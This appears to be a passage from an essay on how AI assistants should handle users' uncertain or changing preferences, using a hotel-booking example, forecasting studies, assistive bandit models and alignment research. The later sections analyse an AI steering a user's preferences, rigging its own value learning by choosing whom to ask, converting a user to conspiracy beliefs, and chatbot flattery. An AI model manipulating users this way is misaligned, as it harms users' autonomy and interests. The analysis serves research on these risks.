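Before June, the assistant could still try to predict what she will want, and it might do this better than she can. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made one decision and later a second that affected how the first turned out. They almost always chose well the second time, and saw themselves do so over 20 or more rounds, yet they kept making the first decision as if they might choose badly later. An assistant with a record of those rounds could easily have corrected them.

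Suppose that Alice estimates the benefit of the stay at between −40 and 60. The assistant has records of her earlier trips showing that she tends to dread them beforehand and enjoy them once there, so it estimates the benefit at between −10 and 90. On the assistant's figures, booking now is worth 45 and holding is worth 40.5. The quasi-option value has fallen from 8 to 0.5, so the assistant should book, even though Alice is still just as unsure.

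The forecast makes waiting less valuable because nine tenths of its range lies above zero, so later news would seldom change the decision. It is no more precise than Alice's guess, since both ranges are 100 wide. A narrower forecast can have the same effect. If the assistant agreed with Alice that the average was 10 but could narrow the range to −15 to 35, the quasi-option value would be 2.25. Booking would be worth 15 and holding 12.25.

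If Alice accepts the forecast, the assistant has added to the pooled information. The difficult case is when she hears it and still believes her own figures. By her figures, booking now would leave her 3 worse off, and by the assistant's, holding would leave her 4.5 worse off. Whose figures to use depends on who has forecast such things better in the past, and the calculation can't settle that.

### How well AI predicts individuals

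A language model can already give a good forecast of what people in general want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and asked each which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But the model was asked for its own preference, not a particular person's, so the result reflects tastes that people share.

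Predicting how one person differs from others is harder. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it imitate that person in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the imitations scored 0.748 for accuracy. Imitations based only on 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between people's answers and their imitations' answers, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged 0.20.

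Some of the rest is predictable. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. It found that 61 per cent of the variation in how far people's answers departed from the average answer to each question was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like one person's dislike of coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. When people already have a view, asking them is therefore much more informative than guessing from a profile.

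Predictions are more accurate with richer material and newer models. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used the interviews and surveys to predict participants' answers to other survey questions and was right 72.8 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The model closed about two thirds of the gap between those two scores.

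The same material did not help the model predict choices that involved real money. In five economic games about trust, sharing and cooperation, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Games with strangers are not much like booking a hotel, but these results suggest that a good forecast of someone's opinions may not be a good forecast of what they will do.

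Everyday behaviour is also difficult to predict. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a month of phone use by 20 people. Its predictions reasonably matched what the user did next in 17.1 per cent of cases, or 26 per cent when the model was highly confident. That is respectable, given how many things a person might do on a phone, but far too low for an assistant to spend Alice's money without asking her.

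Whether people will carry out their plans is a separate problem. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 6,150 markets on the prediction site Manifold in which people invited others to bet on questions such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. The person a market was about supplied 38 per cent of the price movement towards the right answer, while the creators of other markets supplied 9 per cent. That person therefore still held much of the useful information, and much of it came out late. An assistant unsure whether Alice will take the trip has some reason to ask her, and to ask again nearer the time.

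### Predicting someone who cannot answer

Prediction matters most when asking is impossible, as with an unconscious patient. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a language model trained on the patient's messages and posts is unnecessary if the patient left evidence of what they would want, because doctors and relatives can read that evidence themselves, in context. Marchegiani adds that without such evidence, the model generalises from similar people, as Villiger also objected, and makes the result sound personal.

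The dilemma is a useful test of whether a forecast adds anything to the pooled information, but it doesn't account for inferences from that information. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A person could draw the same inferences by hand, but seldom in time for an urgent decision.

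A forecast may also predict the wrong preference. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes what a patient now prefers for a future illness from what the future patient will prefer. It cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in ways nobody had predicted. An assistant that perfectly imitates Alice as she is in March will repeat her mistakes about what she will want in June. A forecast can also change what it predicts. According to *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people may choose differently because they believe an AI has predicted their choice.

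### How much a forecast leaves to learn

The MovieLens data come closest to Alice's situation, because they compare forecasts of an experience with the person's verdict afterwards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found 551 cases in which a member guessed their rating of an unseen film and rated it at least a day later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the guess to all the machine forecasts cut the error by 26 per cent, so the guesses and the machine forecasts each contained information that the other lacked.

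For old films with many ratings, the machine predictions were at least as accurate as the person's own. The trained recommenders, but not the site's own predictions, were also about as good as members at predicting which of two films a member would prefer. This suggests that an assistant can rely on its forecast for familiar kinds of purchase and should ask the user about unusual ones. However, the sample is selective, because only about 2 per cent of the guesses led to a rating the researchers could use.

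We can convert these correlations into money in the hotel example. If we replace Alice's range with a bell curve that has the same average and spread, the quasi-option value is 7.2 before any forecast. We then assume that a forecast of her benefit is as good as the ones in these studies.

| Forecast | Correlation with the outcome | Value the forecast supplies | Average quasi-option value left |
|---|---|---|---|
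| Language model imitating a survey participant | 0.20 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Best trained recommender | 0.59 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| The person's own guess | 0.69 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

A weak forecast is worth almost nothing here because it rarely moves the estimate from 10 to below zero, so it rarely changes what the assistant would do. With a correlation of 0.20, the assistant would be confident enough to give up waiting and take the discount on about one trip in seven, compared with slightly more than half at 0.69. Even a good forecast therefore replaces waiting for only some bookings, and its main use is to identify which ones.

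The table assumes that Alice will know her benefit exactly by the deadline if she waits. The film ratings give a reason to doubt this. The guess and all the machine forecasts combined left about half the variation in ratings unexplained. Some of that came from the mood of the evening, and the rest came from something that members found out by watching the film. They would not have found it out by leaving the film on a list for another month.

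## Whether people learn what they want by waiting or by trying

So far, Alice has learned what the hotel stay is worth to her just by waiting. That makes sense if she is unsure whether she will want company or rest in June, because she will find out when June comes, whatever the assistant does. It makes less sense if she has never been to the mountains and doesn't know whether she likes them. If she can find out only by going, she won't learn anything by holding a reservation until the deadline.

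Economists call learning independent when information arrives with time whatever anyone does, and dependent when it arrives only if someone takes a certain action. Arrow and Fisher assumed independent learning when they argued for postponing irreversible steps. In the 1980s, other economists asked how much of the argument held without that assumption.

### Freeman's challenge to quasi-option value

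One of Freeman's two objections in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984) was that quasi-option value can be negative, even with independent learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which is the value of waiting minus the value of going ahead now.

In the original hotel example, the quasi-option value is 8 and the net benefit of holding the room is 3. Suppose the hotel raises the discount for booking now from 5 to 12. Booking is then worth 22, and the net benefit of holding falls to −4. The assistant should now book, but the quasi-option value is still 8, because the discount doesn't affect what Alice gains by learning after she has waited.

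Fisher and Hanemann are right about this, given their definition. Freeman's figure determines what to do, while quasi-option value corrects an analysis that leaves out learning. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that nobody should add quasi-option value to an analysis that already allows for learning, because that would count the value of learning twice.

The other objection was that sometimes people can get the information only by developing. Fisher and Hanemann accept that their conclusions don't apply then, and that such dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development. But they doubt it is common. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but research on a forest's plants, like that on the wild maize, doesn't require clearing any of it. They count such research as independent learning, although it takes money and effort.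 By the same standard, Alice learns independently when she reads reviews of a mountain hotel, but not when she stays there.

However, reviews can't tell Alice how she will feel on the third day of a walking holiday, so dependent learning is probably more common for personal tastes than for forests. The general theory doesn't cover such cases. In the survey *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) sets out the basic result that the prospect of better information favours more flexible choices, using a model in which the decision maker's actions don't affect what they learn.

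### A trial night and a second trip

Suppose Alice can learn what the stay is worth to her only by spending a night at the hotel. Holding the reservation and doing nothing else is then worth 10, 5 less than booking now. However unsure she is, the quasi-option value of waiting is zero because she learns nothing by waiting.

Suppose she can spend a trial night there before the deadline, at a cost of c in money and trouble, and one night is enough for her to learn what she wants. If the cheap rate expires in the meantime, holding the reservation and taking the trial is worth 18 − c. This is better than holding the reservation without a trial if c is below 8, but better than booking now only if c is below 3. If the hotel kept the cheap rate open until after the trial, the plan would be worth about 21.1 − c, which is better than booking now if c is below about 6.1.

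One night may not be enough to settle the question, especially if it rains. If the trial settles it with probability p, the trial is worth 10 + 8p − c. A trial that costs 1 is then better than booking now only if p is greater than 3/4.

A first stay can also inform later choices. Suppose Alice is planning a second trip to the same hotel in the autumn, at the normal rate, and the second stay will be worth as much to her as the first. The table gives the average value of both trips together.

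| What the assistant does about the first trip | She learns by the first deadline anyway | She learns only by staying there |
|---|---|---|
| Books the cheap rate now | 33 | 33 |
| Holds the reservation | 36 | 28 |
| Declines the trip | 18 | 10 |

If she learns what she wants whether or not she stays, holding beats booking by 3, as it did for a single trip. If she learns only by staying, booking beats holding by 5, because she will take the first trip either way and holding only loses her the discount.

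The bottom row shows how the chance to learn can be a reason to commit. Taking the first trip rather than declining it gains her 15 if she would learn what she wants anyway, and 23 if she can learn it only by going. The extra 8 is the value of what the first stay teaches her about the second. If the first trip cost 20 more, she would expect to lose 5 on it, but she should still go, because the two trips together would be worth 13 if she went and 10 if she declined the first. If five later trips depended on what she learned, she could accept an expected loss of up to 40 on the first.

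This is a reason to commit to the first trip only. If the hotel offered a non-refundable package for both trips, Alice would learn just as much from the first but could no longer act on what she learned. The assistant should refuse the package unless it took more than 8 off the price of the second trip.

Cooke's *Preference discovery and experimentation* (2017) gives this kind of reasoning a foundation like the one Kreps gave to preference for flexibility. In Cooke's model, a person learns what something is worth to them by consuming it, and uses that knowledge when choosing from a later menu. They may therefore choose something they expect to enjoy slightly less in order to learn from it. Such experiments are evidence that a person is unsure of their tastes, just as paying for a longer menu is. An assistant that looked only for requests to keep options open would miss this evidence.

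### Testing part of the decision

Many decisions are matters of degree, so how much someone has to do before they learn anything is important. Freeman assumed that developing nothing gives no information and that any development gives all of it. In that case, leaving everything untouched is never best. The decision maker should either go ahead completely or do the smallest amount possible and then decide. Some tastes are like this, since Alice may need only one mouthful to learn whether she likes a fruit.

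Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume instead that the chance of learning rises with the amount developed, and that information may also arrive independently of development. They use "testing value" to mean the gain from being able to learn by developing, beyond what one would learn anyway.

In their model, testing does not always lead to less preservation. Suppose a landowner loses 0.3 in income by leaving a forest standing this year. After that, the standing forest will be worth either 1 or −2, with equal probability. Research has an even chance of revealing which before next year's decision. Without that information, the owner will clear the forest next year, because its average value is negative. Keeping it this year therefore pays off only if research reveals that the forest is worth 1, which has a one-in-four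 chance of happening. The expected gain is 0.25, less than the 0.3 in lost income, so the owner should clear everything now.

Now suppose the owner also learns by clearing, so that clearing a share s of the forest adds s/2 to the chance of finding out. The best plan in Attanasi and Montesano's model is then to clear 60 per cent. This raises the chance of finding out from 50 to 80 per cent, which makes it worthwhile to keep the other 40 per cent for another year. If the owner couldn't learn by clearing, the best plan would be to clear the whole forest.

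The effect reverses when preservation costs little. If leaving the forest standing cost only 0.2, the research alone would justify keeping all of it, but the chance to learn by clearing would lead the owner to clear 40 per cent. Testing therefore leads to partial clearing, which saves some forest if the owner would otherwise have cleared all of it and loses some if the owner would otherwise have waited.

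The two kinds of learning can also support each other. If there were no research and the cost were 0.3, the owner would have to clear so much to learn anything that clearing everything would be best. Attanasi and Montesano find that whenever testing has value, its value rises with the likelihood of independent information.

The same reasoning applies to a person's belongings. Suppose Alice pays to store a large record collection and doesn't know whether she would miss it. If she is about to sell all of it, her assistant could suggest that she first sell a third and see whether she misses those records. If storage costs her almost nothing and she will soon move to a flat with room for the records, she has less reason to sell any.

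### An assistant for someone who is still learning

Chan and colleagues built the assistive multi-armed bandit to model people who, unlike the human in the standard assistance game, don't know their own rewards. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error, a player chooses repeatedly among several options, each giving random rewards around its own fixed average. The player has to find the best option without losing too much reward on the others.

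Chan and colleagues add an assistant, which acts on the player's behalf. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option, knowing which options the assistant took before and how rewarding each one was.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and takes either that option or a different one.
3. The person experiences the reward. The assistant doesn't see it.

The options could be kinds of holiday, with Alice's enjoyment as the reward. The assistant has to work out what she likes from her suggestions alone, while she is still finding out herself. Chan and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward lost compared with taking the best option every time.

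Their first result concerns a person who already knows what she likes but sometimes slips. If she suggests the best option more often than any other, and her slips are unrelated from round to round, the assistant can simply take whichever option she has suggested most. Its total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. The limit is the sum, over all the worse options, of

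(μ* − μ) / (√f* − √f)²,

where μ* and μ are the average rewards of the best option and the worse one, and f* and f are how often she suggests them. If the sea is worth 10 to Alice and the mountains 6, and she suggests the sea nine times in ten, the assistant will lose at most 10 in total. If she suggests it only six times in ten, the limit is about 198.

No assistant can keep regret from growing when the user is still learning what they want. A player's regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds even if the player sees every reward, because the player always has some reason to check the other options again. An assistant that sees only the user's suggestions has no more information than that player.

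The second result is that an assistant can still help. Suppose the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far. The assistant can follow her most frequent suggestion in most rounds and use the rest to try each option in turn, making these trials rarer over time but never stopping them. She then experiences every option often enough for her averages to become accurate, and the share of rounds spent on worse options approaches zero.

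### How a wrong model of the user locks in a poor option

In the third and fourth results, the assistant always takes the person's most frequent suggestion and never explores. If she suggests the best option most often, the pair will settle on it. But if she is still learning and always suggests whatever has been best so far, the pair may settle permanently on a worse option.

For example, suppose a week by the sea is always worth 10 to Alice. A week in the mountains would be worth 15 on average, but the value varies with the weather, and her first one is worth 4. She goes back to the sea every year after that, so she never corrects her opinion of the mountains. The assistant counts her bookings and becomes more confident each year that she prefers the sea.

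Alice could get stuck like this on her own. But if she occasionally booked the mountains on a whim, she would eventually discover her mistake. If an assistant treated these bookings as accidents and booked the sea instead, she would lose that chance. This is worse than misreading one message, because the assistant's error produces more of the evidence that supports it.

Chan and colleagues also trained assistants on a version in which the assistant decides in each round whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose. Assistants that modelled the person as still learning her tastes behaved in three stages. They first chose varied options to give her experience, then let her choose and watched what she picked, and in the final rounds kept taking the option that seemed best. Assistants that assumed she already knew her tastes skipped the first stage, since she would have had nothing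 to learn from it.

The fifth result is that a worse learner can be easier to help. Suppose that each reward is either 1 or 0, and that the person repeats an option after a 1 and switches at random after a 0. This is a poor strategy for someone acting alone, because she abandons even the best option after a single 0. But the assistant can infer each reward from her next suggestion, and so can follow the best possible strategy instead of her suggestions. A more careful learner, who doesn't change her mind after a single 0, reveals less about her rewards.

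A real user could tell the assistant how much she enjoyed each holiday. They would then have the same information, and only the ordinary bandit problem would remain. They would still have to try things, because neither would know in advance what she would enjoy.

### What the experiments found

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated people. Each game had 50 rounds and four options. Each option had a fixed but unknown probability of paying 1 and otherwise paid nothing. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner, and another to assist someone who already knew the best option but sometimes slipped. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward over the 50 rounds.

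| How the simulated person learns | Assistant trained for this learner | Assistant trained for an expert who slips |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still prove good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
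| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that had an accurate model of how the person learned helped everyone except the nearly optimal learner, who had little to gain and did slightly worse. Chan and colleagues attribute this loss to imperfect training, since an ideal assistant could always copy the person's suggestions. The assistant that treated learners as experts did harm in four cases out of five.

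The person who switched after every loss did poorly alone, but with the right assistant had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner acting alone. Someone who knew their tastes from the start and made no mistakes would have a regret of zero, so 3.2 is also a rough estimate of how much reward a person loses by learning through trying when the person choosing sees every reward.

Across a dozen variants, assistants did better, meaning they had lower regret, with people whose early suggestions revealed more about which option was best. The correlation between this information and regret was −0.82. In a separate test, an observer watched five choices and estimated how good each option was. When it assumed the person was an expert, its estimates for three of the five kinds of learner were worse than if it had seen no choices.

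An assistant usually won't know how its user learns, so the effects of a wrong guess matter. The assistant trained for the first learner in the table improved the results of all four imperfect learners. The one trained for the nearly optimal learner worsened the results of every learner except the fourth. This suggests that designers should not overestimate how systematically people explore. But the evidence is limited, because no people took part and the simulated learners followed simple rules.

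### Later work on learning users

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* is Chan's retrospective on the project, which began in 2017 when Hadfield-Menell suggested studying a person who was still learning their own payoff. Chan thought it very strange that assistance games assumed people already knew their payoffs, because nobody can be sure they will like durian, a pungent fruit, without trying it. The original plan was more general but hard to solve, because the assistant had to track both what the person's tastes might be and what the person might believe about them. Chan now has mixed feelings about narrowing the project to bandits, which removed most of what had made it interesting.

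According to Chan, hardly anyone in AI safety has built on the paper, mainly because assistance games never caught on. Developers instead trained models on people's ratings, without representing doubts people might have about their own preferences. Chan considers assistance games too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. The criticism that they are too hard to apply looks weaker since Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant. But the player in that game knows the goal, so the problem Chan started with remains.

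In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) study a similar problem in recommender systems. They model a user who accepts any suggestion unless they already know of something clearly better. The system sees whether the user accepts but not how much they enjoy the result. An early acceptance may show only curiosity, so refusals are more informative. Yao and colleagues prove that the system can still find the best option, but slowly. Cutting its chance of error from 10 to 1 per cent takes roughly ten times as many recommendations, compared with about twice as many if it could see the user's enjoyment.

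*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies an observer that watches someone learn but can't intervene. It names the assistive bandit as the work closest to its own. It assumes only that the learner's average regret eventually shrinks to zero. The observer can then find out which option the person likes best, simply by predicting that it is whatever they chose last, but it can't in general find out how much they like the others. If someone has always chosen the mountains, the observer can't tell whether they hate the sea or like it just as much, because their choices could be the same either way.

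This is a serious limit for an assistant that must decide which options to keep available. If Alice has settled on the mountains and her usual hotel might close, the assistant needs to know whether the sea is worth 9 to her or 0 to decide how much to pay for a fallback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can learn more from a person who keeps choosing worse options occasionally, and chooses them less often the worse they are. They leave open how much an assistant would gain by also influencing what the person tries, as Chan's assistant does.

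*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) examines a related choice between helping now and teaching. An algorithm decides which features of a problem to show a person, who gradually learns how much each one matters. Showing the more informative features can improve decisions once the person has learned from them, but the slower they learn, the more weight the algorithm must give to future decisions for this to be worthwhile. The person is learning about the world rather than their own tastes, but an assistant deciding whether to suggest an unfamiliar holiday faces the same choice. If Alice takes only one holiday every few years, the assistant should probably book what she already likes.

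### Keeping a way to try and a way back

In the bandit model, every option remains available in the next round, so the assistant can explore without losing anything permanently and never has to decide what to preserve. But most real trials have a deadline, and in some, people lose what they had before.

Suppose Alice has a job worth 10 a year to her and an offer of another that is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0 a year. She can find out which only by doing the new job, and one year would be enough. She is thinking about the next ten years.

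| What she does | Average value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Stays in her present job | 100 |
| Resigns and takes the new job for good | 80 |
| Takes a year's leave to try the new job, then chooses | 125 |

The new job is worth 8 a year on average, so she should not take it if she can't come back. If she can, she expects to lose 2 in the first year, but for the other nine years she will have the better of the two jobs, which is worth 13 a year on average. Arranging the leave is therefore worth up to 25. If the assistant instead persuaded the new employer to keep the offer open for a year while she stayed in her current job, she would know no more at the end of the year than at the start.

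When someone learns by trying, an assistant should therefore protect their chance to try something and turn back afterwards. It might look for short contracts and refundable bookings, or keep the user's old subscription until they have used the new one for a while. It has little reason to pay for options that the user won't try or learn about in some other way.

This differs from keeping as many options open as possible. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes training assistants to increase a person's influence over their surroundings, partly because people may not know their own goals. Such an assistant might usefully secure both the new job and the old one for Alice. But she also needs to spend a year in the new job, when she may have less influence over other things.

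Some choices can't be undone. Nobody can try being a parent for a year, and looking after a friend's children for a weekend is a poor substitute. Trials can also be too expensive for people to bother with. In an online experiment with made-up goods, *Preference discovery* (2025) found that participants learned most but not all of their assigned tastes. An assistant could help by making trials cheaper, if the user wants to explore.

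All of these calculations treat the value of an option as fixed. Chan and colleagues note that preferences change with experience, but in their model each option's average reward stays the same and only the person's knowledge of it changes. They are modelling self-uncertainty, not unformed values. If the new job would be worth 16 to Alice only because a year of doing it had changed what she cared about, the trial would not have revealed something that was already true of her. She could still return to her old job after the year's leave, but she might no longer have the values that made it worth returning to.

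## When the assistant shapes what the user comes to want

A year in a new job might change what Alice cares about. Her assistant might change it too, through what it recommends, how it describes her options and when it asks her about them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* identifies an unsolved problem for assistance games: making sure that AI systems gain nothing by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Quasi-option value doesn't address this problem, because the calculation assumes that the assistant doesn't affect what Alice learns while it waits.

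### How the calculation fails

In the original hotel example, the stay is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice and holding the reservation is worth 18. Suppose that while they wait, the assistant sends her enthusiastic messages about the town. The messages contain no information that is new to her, but they raise her estimate of the stay's worth by 20, whatever it would have been.

At the deadline, her range runs from −20 to 80, so holding was worth 32 by the preferences she has then. It was worth only 16 by the preferences she would have had without the messages, because she now confirms some stays that she would have been right to cancel. An assistant that measured its success by her later preferences would record a gain of 14 when she had lost 2. The quasi-option value would fall from 8 to 2, since she would be less likely to cancel.

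The assistant can also end the uncertainty by shaping what the user comes to want. Suppose again that Alice is equally likely to want the mountains or the sea in June, that the right hotel is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and that keeping both reservations costs 2.

| What the assistant does | Value by what she wants in June | Value by what she would have wanted without steering |
|---|---|---|
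| Keeps both hotels and lets her choose | 8 | 8 |
| Keeps only the seaside hotel | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps only the seaside hotel and talks her into the sea | 10 | 5 |

Steering her is the assistant's best option if we judge by what she wants in June. It also makes the assistant look well informed, because she ends up wanting the sea, as it predicted.

A trial night at a hotel only shows Alice whether she likes it. Here the assistant's action decides the answer.

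### Agents that choose their own values

An assistant that aims at whatever Alice wants can choose its own goal by influencing what she wants. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analysed this problem with an example borrowed from a comedy sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before acting.

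If the agent doesn't know what the answer will be, it should ask. It then has an even chance of scoring 1 for a cake or 3 for the deaths, which averages 2. Without asking, it would cause three deaths and give them half weight, which scores 1.5. But if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking scores 1 and not asking still scores 1.5, so it avoids the question. If cakes were the easier option, it would ask eagerly and give something up to get that answer.

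Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each set of values later must equal the probability it assigns now. The agent can still learn by asking Alice, because her answer can move the probability that she wants the sea from a half to either 0 or 1, as long as the two answers are equally likely. Talking her into the sea breaks the rule because it is certain to move the probability from a half to 1.

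The rule needs strengthening, because an assistant can steer a user without pushing in any one direction on average. Suppose the two hotels are equally likely to turn out cheaper to keep, and the assistant talks Alice into liking whichever one is. The chance that she ends up wanting the sea is still a half, but her tastes now depend on the hotels' prices. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, including which hotel is cheaper. He says he does not know how to build an agent that meets this requirement in general.

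The agent in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. The learning process is "riggable".
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child can't favour either career on average, but the choice of parent still affects the result. The process is "unriggable" but can be influenced.
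- If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is "uninfluenceable".

An assistant has similar choices even with only one person to ask. Armstrong mentions leading questions and questions timed for when people are tired.

The uninfluenceable case is the safe one, but it requires Alice's answer to reveal an existing fact about what she values. If her values are unformed, there is no such fact, and designers need a substitute, such as what she would have come to want without the assistant.

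Armstrong also proposes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. Whenever its goal changes, an adjustment to its score cancels any gain or loss from the change, so the agent has no reason to encourage or resist the change. But such an agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present values. An assistant built this way would have no reason to persuade Alice to prefer the sea, but it would also have no reason to keep the mountain hotel in case she prefers the mountains by June.

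### Which preferences to judge by

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the most general treatment. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts step by step to collect rewards under a fixed rule. In their version, the person's state of mind θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, can change along with the state of the world s. The chance of each next step is

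T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

so the AI's action a can affect both. Each θ has its own reward function, and the same event can be good by one and bad by another. If no course of action is best by every θ the person could reach, the designers have to decide which one counts.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate this at −100 now, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, and doing nothing scores 0, the first two steps cancel out, and from the third step on, converting him scores higher than doing nothing.

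Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards.

| Judge by | What it permits | What it forbids or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Holding people to views they would have outgrown | Serving later changes of mind |
| Preferences at each moment | Changing people if their later satisfaction repays it | Little, over a long enough period |
| Final preferences | Almost any influence that people end up approving of | Any weight for earlier objections |
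| Preferences they would have had without the AI | Some steering, if those preferences favour it | Helping them develop better ones |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Help that leaves their development unchanged | All influence, including teaching |
| The next step only | Quick manipulation, such as clickbait | Long-term planning |
| One set chosen as correct | Whatever that set favours | Depends on who chooses it |
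| Every set they could reach | Only what all of them rate at least as highly as inaction | Often everything except inaction |

Judging the assistant's actions by the user's initial preferences can favor steering the user, even though it seems the obvious protection against steering. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still motivate him to become a poet, and then keep encouraging him for as long as he is miserable.

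They argue that common training methods already use some of these standards implicitly. Recommender systems that maximise clicks roughly follow preferences at each moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to following final preferences, which may help explain why these chatbots flatter.

The last standard in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious. For Bob, it allows only inaction. It also requires a definition of inaction, which they admit can be hard to give. Inaction is especially hard to define when there is a booking deadline, because an assistant that does nothing lets the reservation lapse.

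Carroll and colleagues conclude that each standard either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their analysis already assumes that the AI knows every preference Bob could have and exactly how each action would change them, so giving the assistant more information wouldn't remove the difficulty.

### Governing the change itself

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence people and proposes limits on how. Besides the axiom that people construct preferences through interaction, it has two others: preferences come in layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and they change over time. An assistant should try to improve the user's wellbeing within five constraints:

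- It should not set the layers against each other, for example by serving an urge at the expense of a commitment.
- The person should still endorse the course of events at the end.
- It should not change preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is of what someone wants, the more it should protect their ability to shape their own future.

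The last of these is a direct argument for keeping options open, and it covers preferences that are unstable as well as ones the assistant doesn't know. The second constraint is weak by itself, since Bob the believer would endorse what had happened to him. The third has to prevent that. It measures the distance Δₜ between the person's average preferences at time t with the assistant and under some baseline, and requires

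Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B.

Because Δₜ compares averages, it would not detect the influence of the assistant that talks Alice into whichever hotel is cheaper. On average, her preferences would be the same with or without the assistant.

The paper leaves open how to separate the layers, how to measure distance, which baseline to use and how large δ and B should be. It reports no experiment or simulation, so nobody yet knows whether an assistant could satisfy all five constraints and still be useful. It is best read as a list of decisions designers would have to make.

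### What experiments have found

Several recent experiments measured whether talking to an AI changes what people want or value. The influence was mildest when the chatbots were meant to stay neutral. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on dilemmas that set personal ambition against duties to others. Before writing one of these pieces of advice, three quarters of the participants discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary.

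On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the conversations moved people's own priorities towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the summary did (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The difference had almost disappeared after the next task, which they did without AI. The conversations took longer than reading the summary, so the extra time spent thinking may explain some of the effect.

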